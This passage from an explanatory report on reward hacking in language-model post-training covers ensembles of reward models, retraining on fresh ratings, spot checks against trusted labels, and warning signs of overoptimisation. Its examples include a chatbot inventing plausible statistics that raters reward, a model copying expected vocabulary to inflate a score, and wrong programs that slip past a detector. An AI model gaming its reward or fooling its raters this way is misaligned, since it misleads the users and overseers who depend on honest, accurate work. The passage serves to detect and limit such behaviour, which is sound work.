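*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, recommends such groups, called *ensembles*, as a practical way to allow for uncertainty. According to the title of a 2023 paper that Aouad and colleagues cite, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". They can detect errors that the models make separately, but not a bias that all five learned from the same nurses.

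### Collecting fresh ratings

Another option is to pause training now and then, have people rate the system's latest answers, and train a new reward model on the results. This directly addresses the cause that Gao and colleagues suspect, because the reward model learns about the unusual answers that training has produced. From their fitted RL curve, they calculate that splitting the same total drift into $k$ rounds would improve true quality by a further

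$$\beta\, d \ln k.$$

Going from one round to four would therefore help as much as going from four to sixteen. This prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, and it wasn't tested. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, likewise reports that retraining on fresh feedback slows overoptimisation but helps less each time.

Fresh ratings can correct only the faults that raters can see. The nurses will notice if the chatbot starts asking patients forty questions and will mark it down, but if it starts inventing plausible statistics, they may reward them in every round. Repeated rounds could then remove the obvious faults and leave the ones that the nurses can't detect.

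### Checking against trusted labels

To find errors that all the raters share, the company needs information from outside the ratings. It can regularly have specialists check a random sample of the current chatbot's answers, with the sample size calculated as in the section on trusted labels. Answers from before training wouldn't help, because they don't contain the faults that training has introduced. In the legal example, even 84 questions were enough to show a problem within the first tenth of training, when the number of correct answers fell from 42 to 28.

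These checks can show the company when to stop, but they don't fix the reward. They also become less reliable with overuse. If the company scores 100 versions of the chatbot on the same small set of labels and keeps the best, part of that version's score will be due to luck, as with the best of 100 answers. The company should set aside some labels for a final test.

When the raters see only part of the work, a trusted label has to come from someone who sees all of it. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive ratings based on the full record with many cheap ones based on the usual partial view. For the software assistant, an engineer could inspect the computer itself after a random sample of tasks.

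### Signs that training has gone too far

The clearest warning sign is that the reward rises while accuracy on trusted labels stays level or falls. *Better Call Reward* also tracks the correlation between reward and accuracy over recent answers. The correlation stayed near zero, so a higher reward was no longer evidence of a better answer.

Some warning signs can be detected without trusted labels. A steady increase in length, citations or technical vocabulary suggests that the system is learning to look good, especially if nobody asked for those things. So does a sudden jump in one measure while related ones stay flat. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a case in which an automated change to a prompt raised a score for the quality of a model's reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects.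 Growing disagreement among reward models is also a warning sign, because it suggests that the system's answers no longer resemble the ones people rated.

Spot checks by developers may not be enough, because an answer that fools a rater can also fool a developer. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from their model's internal activity, but their method did little better than guessing, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. A company can instead give some raters much more time, or access to the full record, and compare their verdicts with those of the usual raters. If approval is rising only among the usual raters, the chatbot is probably getting better at passing their checks rather than at answering questions.
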